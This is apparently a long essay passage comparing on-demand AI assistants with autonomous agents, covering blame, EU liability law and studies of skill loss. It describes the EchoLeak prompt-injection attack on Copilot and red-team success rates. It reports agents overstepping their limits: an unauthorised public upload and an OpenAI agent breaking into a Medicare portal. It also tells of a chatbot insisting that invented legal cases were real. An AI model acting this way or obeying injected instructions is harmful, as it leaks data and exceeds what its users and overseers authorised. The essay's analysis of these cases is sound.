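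Among the flagged sessions in which users approved steps manually, 6.3% contained an action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, where an automated check reviews the steps, the figure was 2.4%. The sample included only sessions that already looked suspicious, so the rates in ordinary sessions must be much lower. The comparison between modes is uncertain because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

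People could refuse steps in the sessions behind the 6.3% figure, but serious unrequested harm still occurred. This fits the low catch rate in the planted-command experiment.

Anthropic also describes errors that the automated check stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. As at PocketOS, the agent worked around an obstacle in a way that nobody had authorised. An on-demand assistant can instead report that the upload failed and let the user decide what to try next. This is less convenient when the workaround is harmless, but it keeps an obstacle in a small task from leading to a much larger action.

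### Data the assistant can read

Acting only on request limits when an assistant acts, but not what it can read once the user makes a request. For example, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that could have let an outsider steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee a single email.

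An attacker emailed an employee instructions for Copilot, phrased to look like ordinary business text. Copilot could read her emails and any files she had access to. When she later asked it a question about her work, it could retrieve that email along with genuine documents and follow the instructions. Her software would then send confidential information to the attacker as it displayed the answer. She didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

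Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. The two companies made the flaw public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click", but their account assumes that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. Copilot therefore did wait for a request, and that request gave the attacker's text an opportunity to take effect. However carefully the employee read the answer, she couldn't have protected herself by rejecting it, because the leak would have happened as soon as the answer appeared on her screen.

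The underlying weakness is that a language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as one body of text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, as OpenAI's Model Spec requires, but they can't filter ordinary language as strictly as a form with fixed fields. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside material separate from internal documents, giving the assistant only the access it needs, and restricting where its output can send data. They acknowledge that an assistant that ignores outside emails will miss some useful information.

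Tests of newer systems suggest that protection varies a lot between products. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each on coding agents available in July 2026. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with an automatic reviewer and 19.03% when the agent had full access. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. The tests covered agents, so they don't show how well today's on-demand office assistants would resist a similar email.

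How much an on-demand assistant can leak depends on the kind of request it accepts. A command such as "shorten this" needs only the selected paragraph, so an outsider's email never enters the model's input. To answer a question such as "what did we agree with the supplier?", the assistant has to search the mailbox, to which anyone can send email.

### Where the on-demand design helps

The on-demand design offers most protection against bad actions and least against data leaks.

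| Exposure | Effect of acting only on request | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions that the system carries out | Large reduction if the assistant has no means of acting alone | Narrow access, delayed deletion, separate backups |
| Bad proposals that the user accepts | Small reduction, and only if she checks them | Tests, expert review, explicit requests for a security check |
| Leaks of data that the system reads | Little or none | Limits on what it can read and where it can send data |

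The Replit and PocketOS cases support Feng and colleagues' view that the operator role suits high-stakes work, provided that the assistant can't act alone. If the assistant has no way to delete a live database, that error can't occur unless the user runs the command herself, whereas a yes button before each command protects her only as often as she catches the bad ones.

Programmers often copy a suggested command into another window and run it with their own access rights, which are frequently much broader than the assistant's.

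## Who answers for the result?

Suppose a programmer runs a command that an AI assistant suggested, and it deletes her shop's order records. She asked for the command, could read it first and ran it herself, so most people would hold her responsible. If an autonomous agent runs the same command, there may be no person who chose it. Courts have so far tended to hold whoever used the system's output responsible. With an on-demand assistant, that is often the user, but it can also be the company that offered the assistant.

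### From control to responsibility

Answering for a result can mean explaining it, putting it right or bearing the loss. The case for expecting this of the user is that people are responsible for what they could have prevented and had reason to foresee. The user of an on-demand assistant chooses each step, knows what it is for and sees each proposal before it takes effect, so she could have prevented a harmful result by rejecting the proposal. If she accepts it, she answers for it, much as a manager answers for a letter she signs even if someone else drafted it.

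Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes expert work partly because it can be unclear who is accountable when the user is hardly involved, which can have legal consequences. With an on-demand assistant, an investigator can look up what the user requested, what the assistant proposed and what the user accepted. With an agent, the investigator may have a log of every action but no evidence that anyone wanted those actions.

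Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy it operates at, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new environment. They suggest the certificates mainly for assessing risk and combining several agents, but a certificate could also help settle a dispute about blame. If an agent certified for the operator level deleted a database nobody had asked it to touch, the user could show that it had gone beyond what its maker had promised.

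The argument is weakest where it assumes that the user could have prevented the harm. The developers Mousavi and colleagues studied could have rejected unsafe code, but most of them probably didn't know what was missing from it. A customer whose data leaks is unlikely to accept that excuse from a professional. But the programmer can be fully answerable to her customers while the assistant's maker is also at fault for offering unsafe code, because holding one responsible doesn't make the other less so.

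### The moral crumple zone

The best-known objection comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for its failure, even if she had little control over it.

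One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which disabled the autopilot and left control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sense of what the other was doing, so at one point a pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

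At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. Newspapers blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the control room's designers.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

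Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and newspapers reported a computer error. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident, when people can see the operator but not the system's design.

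Her article is about public blame, not legal liability. She picked the cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She accepts that society has to hold people accountable, because it can't usefully hold a machine accountable, but she objects that the search for a responsible person so often ends with the operator.

### When the objection applies to an on-demand assistant

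The Three Mile Island pattern fits an on-demand assistant better than the Air France pattern does, because the user may have to judge a proposal with information that the assistant selected or that nobody can check in the time available. The Air France pattern hardly fits, because the pilots had to take over suddenly from a system that had been flying the plane, while the assistant's user was in control all along and doesn't have to decide in seconds.

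| Situation | What the user can do | Is she a crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer reviews a two-line fix to her own code | Read it, test it, reject it | No, if she had time to check |
| A clerk uses a summary of files she isn't allowed to open | Reject it, but not check it | Yes, largely |
| An engineer has to approve more generated code than anyone could read in a day | Reject any of it in theory, but read little of it | Yes, and her employer shares the blame |
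| An amateur publishes payment code that she can't assess | Decide not to publish it | Partly, depending on what the maker told her the product could do |
| An agent's user answers the fiftieth approval prompt of a session | Stop one step of a plan she may not have made | Yes, if she had no realistic way to judge the step |

The last row is the closest to Elish's cases. Tesla proposed in 2015 that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver confirmed the move with the turn signal. The car would choose the manoeuvre, but the driver's click would make it look like her decision. An approval prompt can likewise make an agent's choice look like the user's. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a planted dangerous command through.

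An on-demand assistant therefore keeps its user out of the crumple zone only if she has the time, information and knowledge to reject a bad proposal. Because the assistant waits for her request, she has time if her employer allows it, but she may still lack the information or knowledge.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers provide the clearest test, because they use chatbots on demand and have to sign what they file. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for precedents and received several that didn't exist. When he asked whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. A colleague signed the filing without checking it.

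In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. The offence included both citing invented cases and standing by them after the airline and the court had questioned whether they existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and the rule has no exception for errors made by AI tools.

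Elish's objection is weak here. The lawyers chose the question, had weeks to check the answer and had the training to do so. One of them said the firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, which may explain why he turned to ChatGPT, but not why he cited decisions he had never read in full.

In later cases, lawyers relied on research that other people had done with AI. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim against two banks in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court called it extraordinary that the solicitor had depended on his client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. It also told the leaders of the profession to take practical measures, since guidance alone had not been enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from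 July 2025, the judge thought fines had failed as a deterrent. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. She did not sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI.

The duty was the same in 2026. In February a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* over a brief with fabricated material. The court indicated it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of such decisions, had recorded more than 500 worldwide before the end of 2025.

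Many of the people in that database had no lawyer. Like the lawyers, someone who represents herself chooses the question and files the answer. But she is closer to a crumple zone than they were, because she may not know how to look up a precedent or that a chatbot can make one up. Courts still expect her not to mislead them, though they can consider her inexperience when setting a penalty.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

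In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the company that deployed an on-demand system had to answer for it, rather than the user. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, according to another page of its website, and it refused to pay him the difference.

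Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

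Moffatt had asked the question and acted on the answer, as the New York lawyers had. If accepting the output were enough to make someone responsible, he would have borne the loss. The airline said he could have checked the other page, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was accurate and another was not.

The two outcomes are consistent if whoever presents an assistant's output is responsible to the person or body receiving it. The lawyers answered to the court because they had submitted invented cases to it, and Air Canada answered to a customer because it had given him wrong information. By the same reasoning, if an assistant's bad suggestion makes our online shop charge the wrong amount, the shop answers to its customers, and its programmer answers to the shop. The tribunal's decision in the Air Canada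 case doesn't bind other courts, so it illustrates how judges may think but isn't a settled rule.

### The agent that opened Medicare files

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, which holds data on more than 27 million people.

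*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent was an internal OpenAI system that no customer had used. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server run its instructions without a password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

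OpenAI supplied the task but denies that anyone directed the break-in. Kwon told the committee that the models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). The agent chose the steps that led from the research question to the hacked server. With an on-demand assistant, a person would have had to request or accept the hack, and investigators could have asked that person why.

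The company took responsibility in the sense of apologising and explaining, but it did so late. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI wrote to the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, using a public address for security tips. Agency staff first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident more than a week after that. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts first, and now thought it better to inform people early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

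In the same testimony, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents. The advice is sensible, but it moves some of the burden to the victims. Elish noticed something similar in Google's reports on its self-driving cars. Google attributed nearly every collision to other drivers, although the cars' unusual caution may have contributed to some of them.

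According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the agent had broken no current law. The site gives little detail about that legal conclusion. Criminal offences often require proof that a person intended or knew something, which is hard to show if the person only asked for research on medical spending.

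In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, with legislation due in parliament in 2027. The government is also considering making it an offence to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Prosecutors might then not have to find someone who directed the agent, because the company's failure to control it would be the offence. OpenAI had told the committee it would welcome a duty to report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* notes that the company has also promised to notify affected parties immediately and to monitor its models more closely during training.

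### The Linux kernel's signature rule

Some organisations avoid disputes about blame by naming the responsible person in advance. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, require every contribution to include a line beginning "Signed-off-by", which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. After a discussion at a 2025 maintainers' meeting, the developers wrote down how this requirement applies to AI and published the rules with Linux 7.0 (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026).

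*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires the person who submits the code to review everything the AI generated, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. An AI system must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally make that certification. The version published with Linux 7.0 also tells contributors to name the tool and model in an "Assisted-by" line, to help track how the role of AI develops.

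The rules allow the AI to find and reproduce a bug, write and test a fix, and draft the message. But it must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself. The system may therefore work like an autonomous agent on the contributor's own computer, but to the rest of the project its work is only a proposal until a person submits it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand the work they sign and submit, and to be able to defend it when reviewers ask questions. If they can't, they should not submit it, and maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. Contributors should expect more scrutiny the more of their work a tool has generated. Spelling corrections, simple completions and other trivial help are exempt.

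This answers part of Elish's objection, because the rule ties responsibility to understanding, not just to a click. It also works well for volunteers and companies that can decide not to submit a patch. An employee whose manager expects twenty patches a week may not feel free to hold one back, and the kernel's rules can't change that.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off

A company can also require a second person's approval, as Amazon reportedly planned to do for AI-assisted changes by its less senior engineers. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, traced the claim to a Financial Times article from March, which cited an internal email about recent outages of Amazon's shop. Amazon denied introducing such a requirement, so the report is evidence of a plan at most.

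In a public statement, Amazon acknowledged that one of the recent outages had involved an AI tool, but said that none had involved AI-written code. According to the statement, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to user error and to its own systems, which let the error have a wider effect than it should have.

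The engineer seems to have used the tool much like an on-demand assistant, acting on its advice. "User error" is accurate in that the engineer took the step, and a careful colleague might have checked the advice. But someone else had left the wiki out of date, and others had built systems in which one mistake could spread. Amazon says it has updated its guidance. If Amazon had only disciplined the engineer, the tool could have given the next engineer the same advice.

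An earlier outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, involved an agent. The Stack reports that AWS blamed the December incident on an engineer's overly broad permissions, "not an AI autonomy issue". A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Both accounts can be true, because an agent with broad permissions can do more damage, especially if nobody reviews its actions. After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

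A second signature can weaken each person's sense of responsibility, because the engineer may assume that the reviewer will catch any mistake, and the reviewer may assume that the engineer has already checked. It helps to record what each of them is supposed to verify, as the kernel's rules do for the contributor.

### What the product terms leave to the user

The makers of AI systems assign most of the responsibility to users by contract. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals require the user to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. They limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under GitHub's terms for Copilot, customers remain responsible for their code, including any suggestions they accept. In its October 2025 consumer terms, Microsoft described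 Copilot as being for entertainment purposes only and told people to use it at their own risk, which is hard to reconcile with advertising it as a help at work.

A duty to check the output at least suits an on-demand assistant, since the user sees each proposal. The same clause is much harder to follow for someone whose agent makes hundreds of changes while she is asleep. A small cap on damages is also out of proportion to the losses either design can cause a business. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed owning software without being liable for it as a barrier to accountability.

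Makers do accept some risks. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, provided they use its built-in filters. Business customers can sometimes negotiate other terms. But the copyright promise doesn't cover other losses, such as a shop's lost orders.

These contracts bind only the parties. A lawyer can't use her chatbot's terms to get a court to fine the chatbot's maker, and a shop's customer hasn't agreed to any limit on what the maker owes him. National law can also override the terms, particularly for consumers.

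### Human oversight and liability in the European Union

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates how companies design and use certain AI systems, and the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation.

| Rule | Original start | Start after changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
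| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | No change |

In July 2026, the EU postponed the first two dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Article 14 of the Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

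These duties directly address Elish's concern, because an overseer without training or authority would be a crumple zone. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a maker could provide a clear display and a stop button and still have users who approve nearly everything. Testing whether users catch planted errors would be better evidence of effective oversight than a description of these features.

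Most on-demand assistants fall outside Article 14. An ordinary coding or email assistant isn't high-risk, though the same technology could be if an employer used it to rank job applicants. The Act also exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk, such as those that only do a preparatory task or improve work a person has already completed. This exemption favours assistants that leave the decision to a person, but it never covers systems that profile individuals.

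The Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that this is excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the person shows that it is likely. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract, so a cap like OpenAI's would not apply to such a claim.

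The directive also limits how far a maker can avoid liability by blaming the user. If a defective product and another person's act together injure someone, the maker's liability to the victim is not reduced. But if the victim's own fault contributed, a court may reduce or deny the compensation. A user who accepted a bad proposal without reading it could therefore recover less for her injury than a bystander could.

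It is less clear how the directive applies to what an assistant writes. Under the recitals, which explain the law's intentions, information is not a product, and "the mere source code of software" counts as information. The directive might therefore not cover a bad line of code in a suggestion, even though it covers the finished program that contains the line. If that program controls a heater that burns someone, the victim can claim against the company that sold the heater, whether a person or an assistant wrote the line.

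The directive would not cover most of the losses described so far. It compensates private individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database, and a customer whom the online shop overcharged by a few cents would have to rely on ordinary contract law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue when someone was at fault for harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

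## Does help on demand protect skill?

The user of an on-demand assistant can reject a bad proposal only if she knows enough to recognise it. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for people who are learning a skill, which seems sensible because a user who plans the job and does much of the work gets practice at both. She wouldn't get that practice if an agent did it all.

Experiments published since 2024 only partly support the idea that help on demand protects skill. A user who holds the plan can ask for either answers or hints and explanations. People who used an assistant to get answers usually did worse later without it than people who had never had it. People who asked for hints or explanations did about as well as those without an assistant, and sometimes better.

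Education researchers call these two habits instrumental and executive help-seeking. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that learners who seek instrumental help ask for the least support they need to keep reasoning on their own, while those who seek executive help hand over both the task and the thinking. The programmer with the online shop is seeking executive help if she types "fix this test", and instrumental help if she asks why three times 0.10 doesn't come to exactly 0.30, in which case she still has to write the fix.

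Only a test without the assistant can show what a user has learned. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, warns against confusing the quality of assisted work with what a person can later do alone. One can improve while the other declines. Recalling a fact or finding one's own mistake makes practice feel harder but often produces more lasting learning, so an assistant that removes this difficulty may also take away useful practice.

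### Chess players with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested on-demand help in a 12-week training programme for chess club members. The 216 players all had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). Players received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the app they used. Each player trained against a chess engine set to her level. At certain critical positions, the app told her that there was a best move but not what it was. After she moved, it either confirmed that she had found the best move or showed it to her and explained why it mattered. Everyone received these automatic tips. The researchers also gave one randomly selected group a button they could click to see the best move, the idea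 behind it and a suggested continuation.

The players with the button got all the help the other group got and could request more. Press accounts can give the wrong impression of this design. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* describes one group as receiving guidance at set intervals and the other as requesting help whenever it chose, which sounds as if the second group had to ask for everything.

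Players with the button improved by 30%, and those without it improved by 64%. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the gap was still there in tests weeks after training ended.

### Why the players kept clicking

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis attributes the loss mainly to missed "productive struggle", meaning effort on problems that are hard for the learner but within her reach. Players learned less when they asked for help with such positions. Asking about positions that were trivial or far too difficult for them made little difference.

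Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. Many said that clicking it reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. But less practice probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If improvement rose in proportion to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%, still well above 30%.

Players clicked the button about five times per game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth. Beginners and advanced players both overused it. The button reduced learning less for players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, which the researchers took as a sign of motivation. Even the most motivated players learned less with the button than without it.

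The players understood the risk. One said that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on". According to Glessmer, when asked what kind of training they would prefer in future, 40% of the players with the button chose no tips at all, which was the most popular choice.

The experiment is strong evidence that people can understand the risk of on-demand help and still not use it sensibly. It is weaker evidence against on-demand help in general, because the button always gave the solution, never just a hint. The researchers therefore couldn't separate the effect of choosing when to get help from the effect of seeing the answer. Glessmer suggests that people might learn more from an AI that offered them things to consider instead of a clear correct answer.

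The players also kept the plan only partly, because a plan in chess is largely a choice of moves, and by the end of the programme they were revealing one move in every three or four. The automatic tips left that choice to the player, much like a mark next to a suspicious line of code.

The players with the button still improved. Glessmer reports that both groups made more progress than players outside the study. Those outside players weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways, such as how keen they were to improve.

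### Hints instead of solutions

Hamsa and Osbert Bastani had earlier helped run a larger trial in high-school mathematics, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave nearly a thousand students one of two versions of GPT-4, or no AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had extra instructions to protect learning and, according to Fan, offered hints instead of solutions.

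| Tool | Grades in practice, compared with no AI | Grades in a later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable loss |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch". They assigned the tools at random instead of comparing students who happened to ask for different things, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of hints than most of the studies that followed. The instructions may have changed other things besides the hints, though, and Fan thinks the result suggests but does not establish that better design can prevent the harm. The 127% gain also applies only to practice. The exam result is a much more modest success, since the students with GPT Tutor seem to have lost little or nothing.

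GPT Tutor also helped students on demand, but it didn't always give them what they asked for. That would be frustrating in a tool for work, because a programmer whose shop is overcharging customers needs a fix rather than a hint. Anthropic points to separate learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, which let users decide when they want to learn. The chess experiment gives some reason to fear that people will turn such a mode off just when the work becomes hard enough to teach them something.

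Hints can also be too vague to help. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to do as when it only prompted them to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. Students can revise an essay without learning to write better, but a novice who can't act on a hint won't learn much from it.

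### Engineers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers with a typical on-demand assistant. It sat in a sidebar, could read the user's code and would write the correct solution if asked. According to a summary by Anthropic, which ran the study, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers. They used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while they wait for something to finish. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some had the assistant and some didn't, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

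The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check an assistant's proposals. Anthropic suspects that the engineers without AI learned to debug because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

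Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the users of the assistant by what they did with it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
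| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. But Shen and Tamkin used the quiz scores to divide the patterns into low and high, so some gap between the halves was inevitable. The groups are also tiny, and engineers who ask about concepts may already be better or more curious. Anthropic draws no causal conclusion from these patterns.

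The four people who scored 39% and the two who scored 86% all let the assistant write the code, but the two higher scorers then asked about what it had written. If a larger experiment confirmed the difference, it would mean that users can let the assistant write the code and still learn, provided that they ask questions about it. People who asked only about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

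### Giving up sooner

Help on demand may also affect how long people persist with a problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fractions. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

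In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these last problems and skipped 20%, compared with 73% and 11% for people who had worked alone. Part of this gap may have come from a design flaw, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least three practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the group without AI.

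At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said mainly for answers, and 27% said for hints or clarifications.

| Group | Last problems solved | Last problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used the AI for hints or clarifications | 76% | 5% |
| Had no AI | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked for hints therefore did as well as those who had no AI, but no better. Liu and colleagues caution that asking for hints didn't necessarily cause this result, because people chose how to use the assistant.

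In the same experiment, the remaining 12% of the AI group said they hadn't used the assistant, and they solved 89% of the last problems. They did much better than the group that had no AI, but both had practised without help, so practice can't explain the difference. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the easy test beforehand showed no significant difference. The same may be true to a lesser degree of people who asked for hints.

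The pay may also have mattered, because participants received a fixed sum however many questions they got right. A commenter on Glessmer's blog objects that this rewarded speed, and that people who had got through a dozen questions without thinking had little reason to start. The people without AI were paid the same way, so pay alone can't explain the difference. But some of those who skipped problems may have been annoyed at losing a shortcut, and that annoyance would probably wear off.

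### When constant access worked better

Hamsa Bastani suggests making people wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, before they can see a hint, or limiting how often they can ask. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a discouraging result from an experiment with a longer wait. In the experiment, 334 university students studied an economics text for 25 minutes. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got it after ten minutes of reading alone, and some never had it. All of them then took a test without the tutor or the text.

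Students who had the tutor throughout did better than those who had to wait for it, by 0.21 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted that the wait would help. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). Students with constant access also scored 8.6% higher than students without a tutor, while those who had to wait did not do significantly better than students without one. Students who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor became available, whereas those with constant access began to use it gradually as they read.

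The students had no problems to solve as they studied, so the tutor had no solutions to reveal, which may be why this result seems to contradict the chess experiment. They could ask the tutor to explain the text, which is closer to instrumental help. The gains went mainly to students who knew less at the start and to those who said they were less prone to procrastinate or seek distraction. As in the chess experiment, people who could manage their own effort benefited more from the help.

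Fan reports a similar pattern from an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations of concepts. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they had to work alone. These participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the same doubt applies as with the fractions.

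### How long the loss lasts

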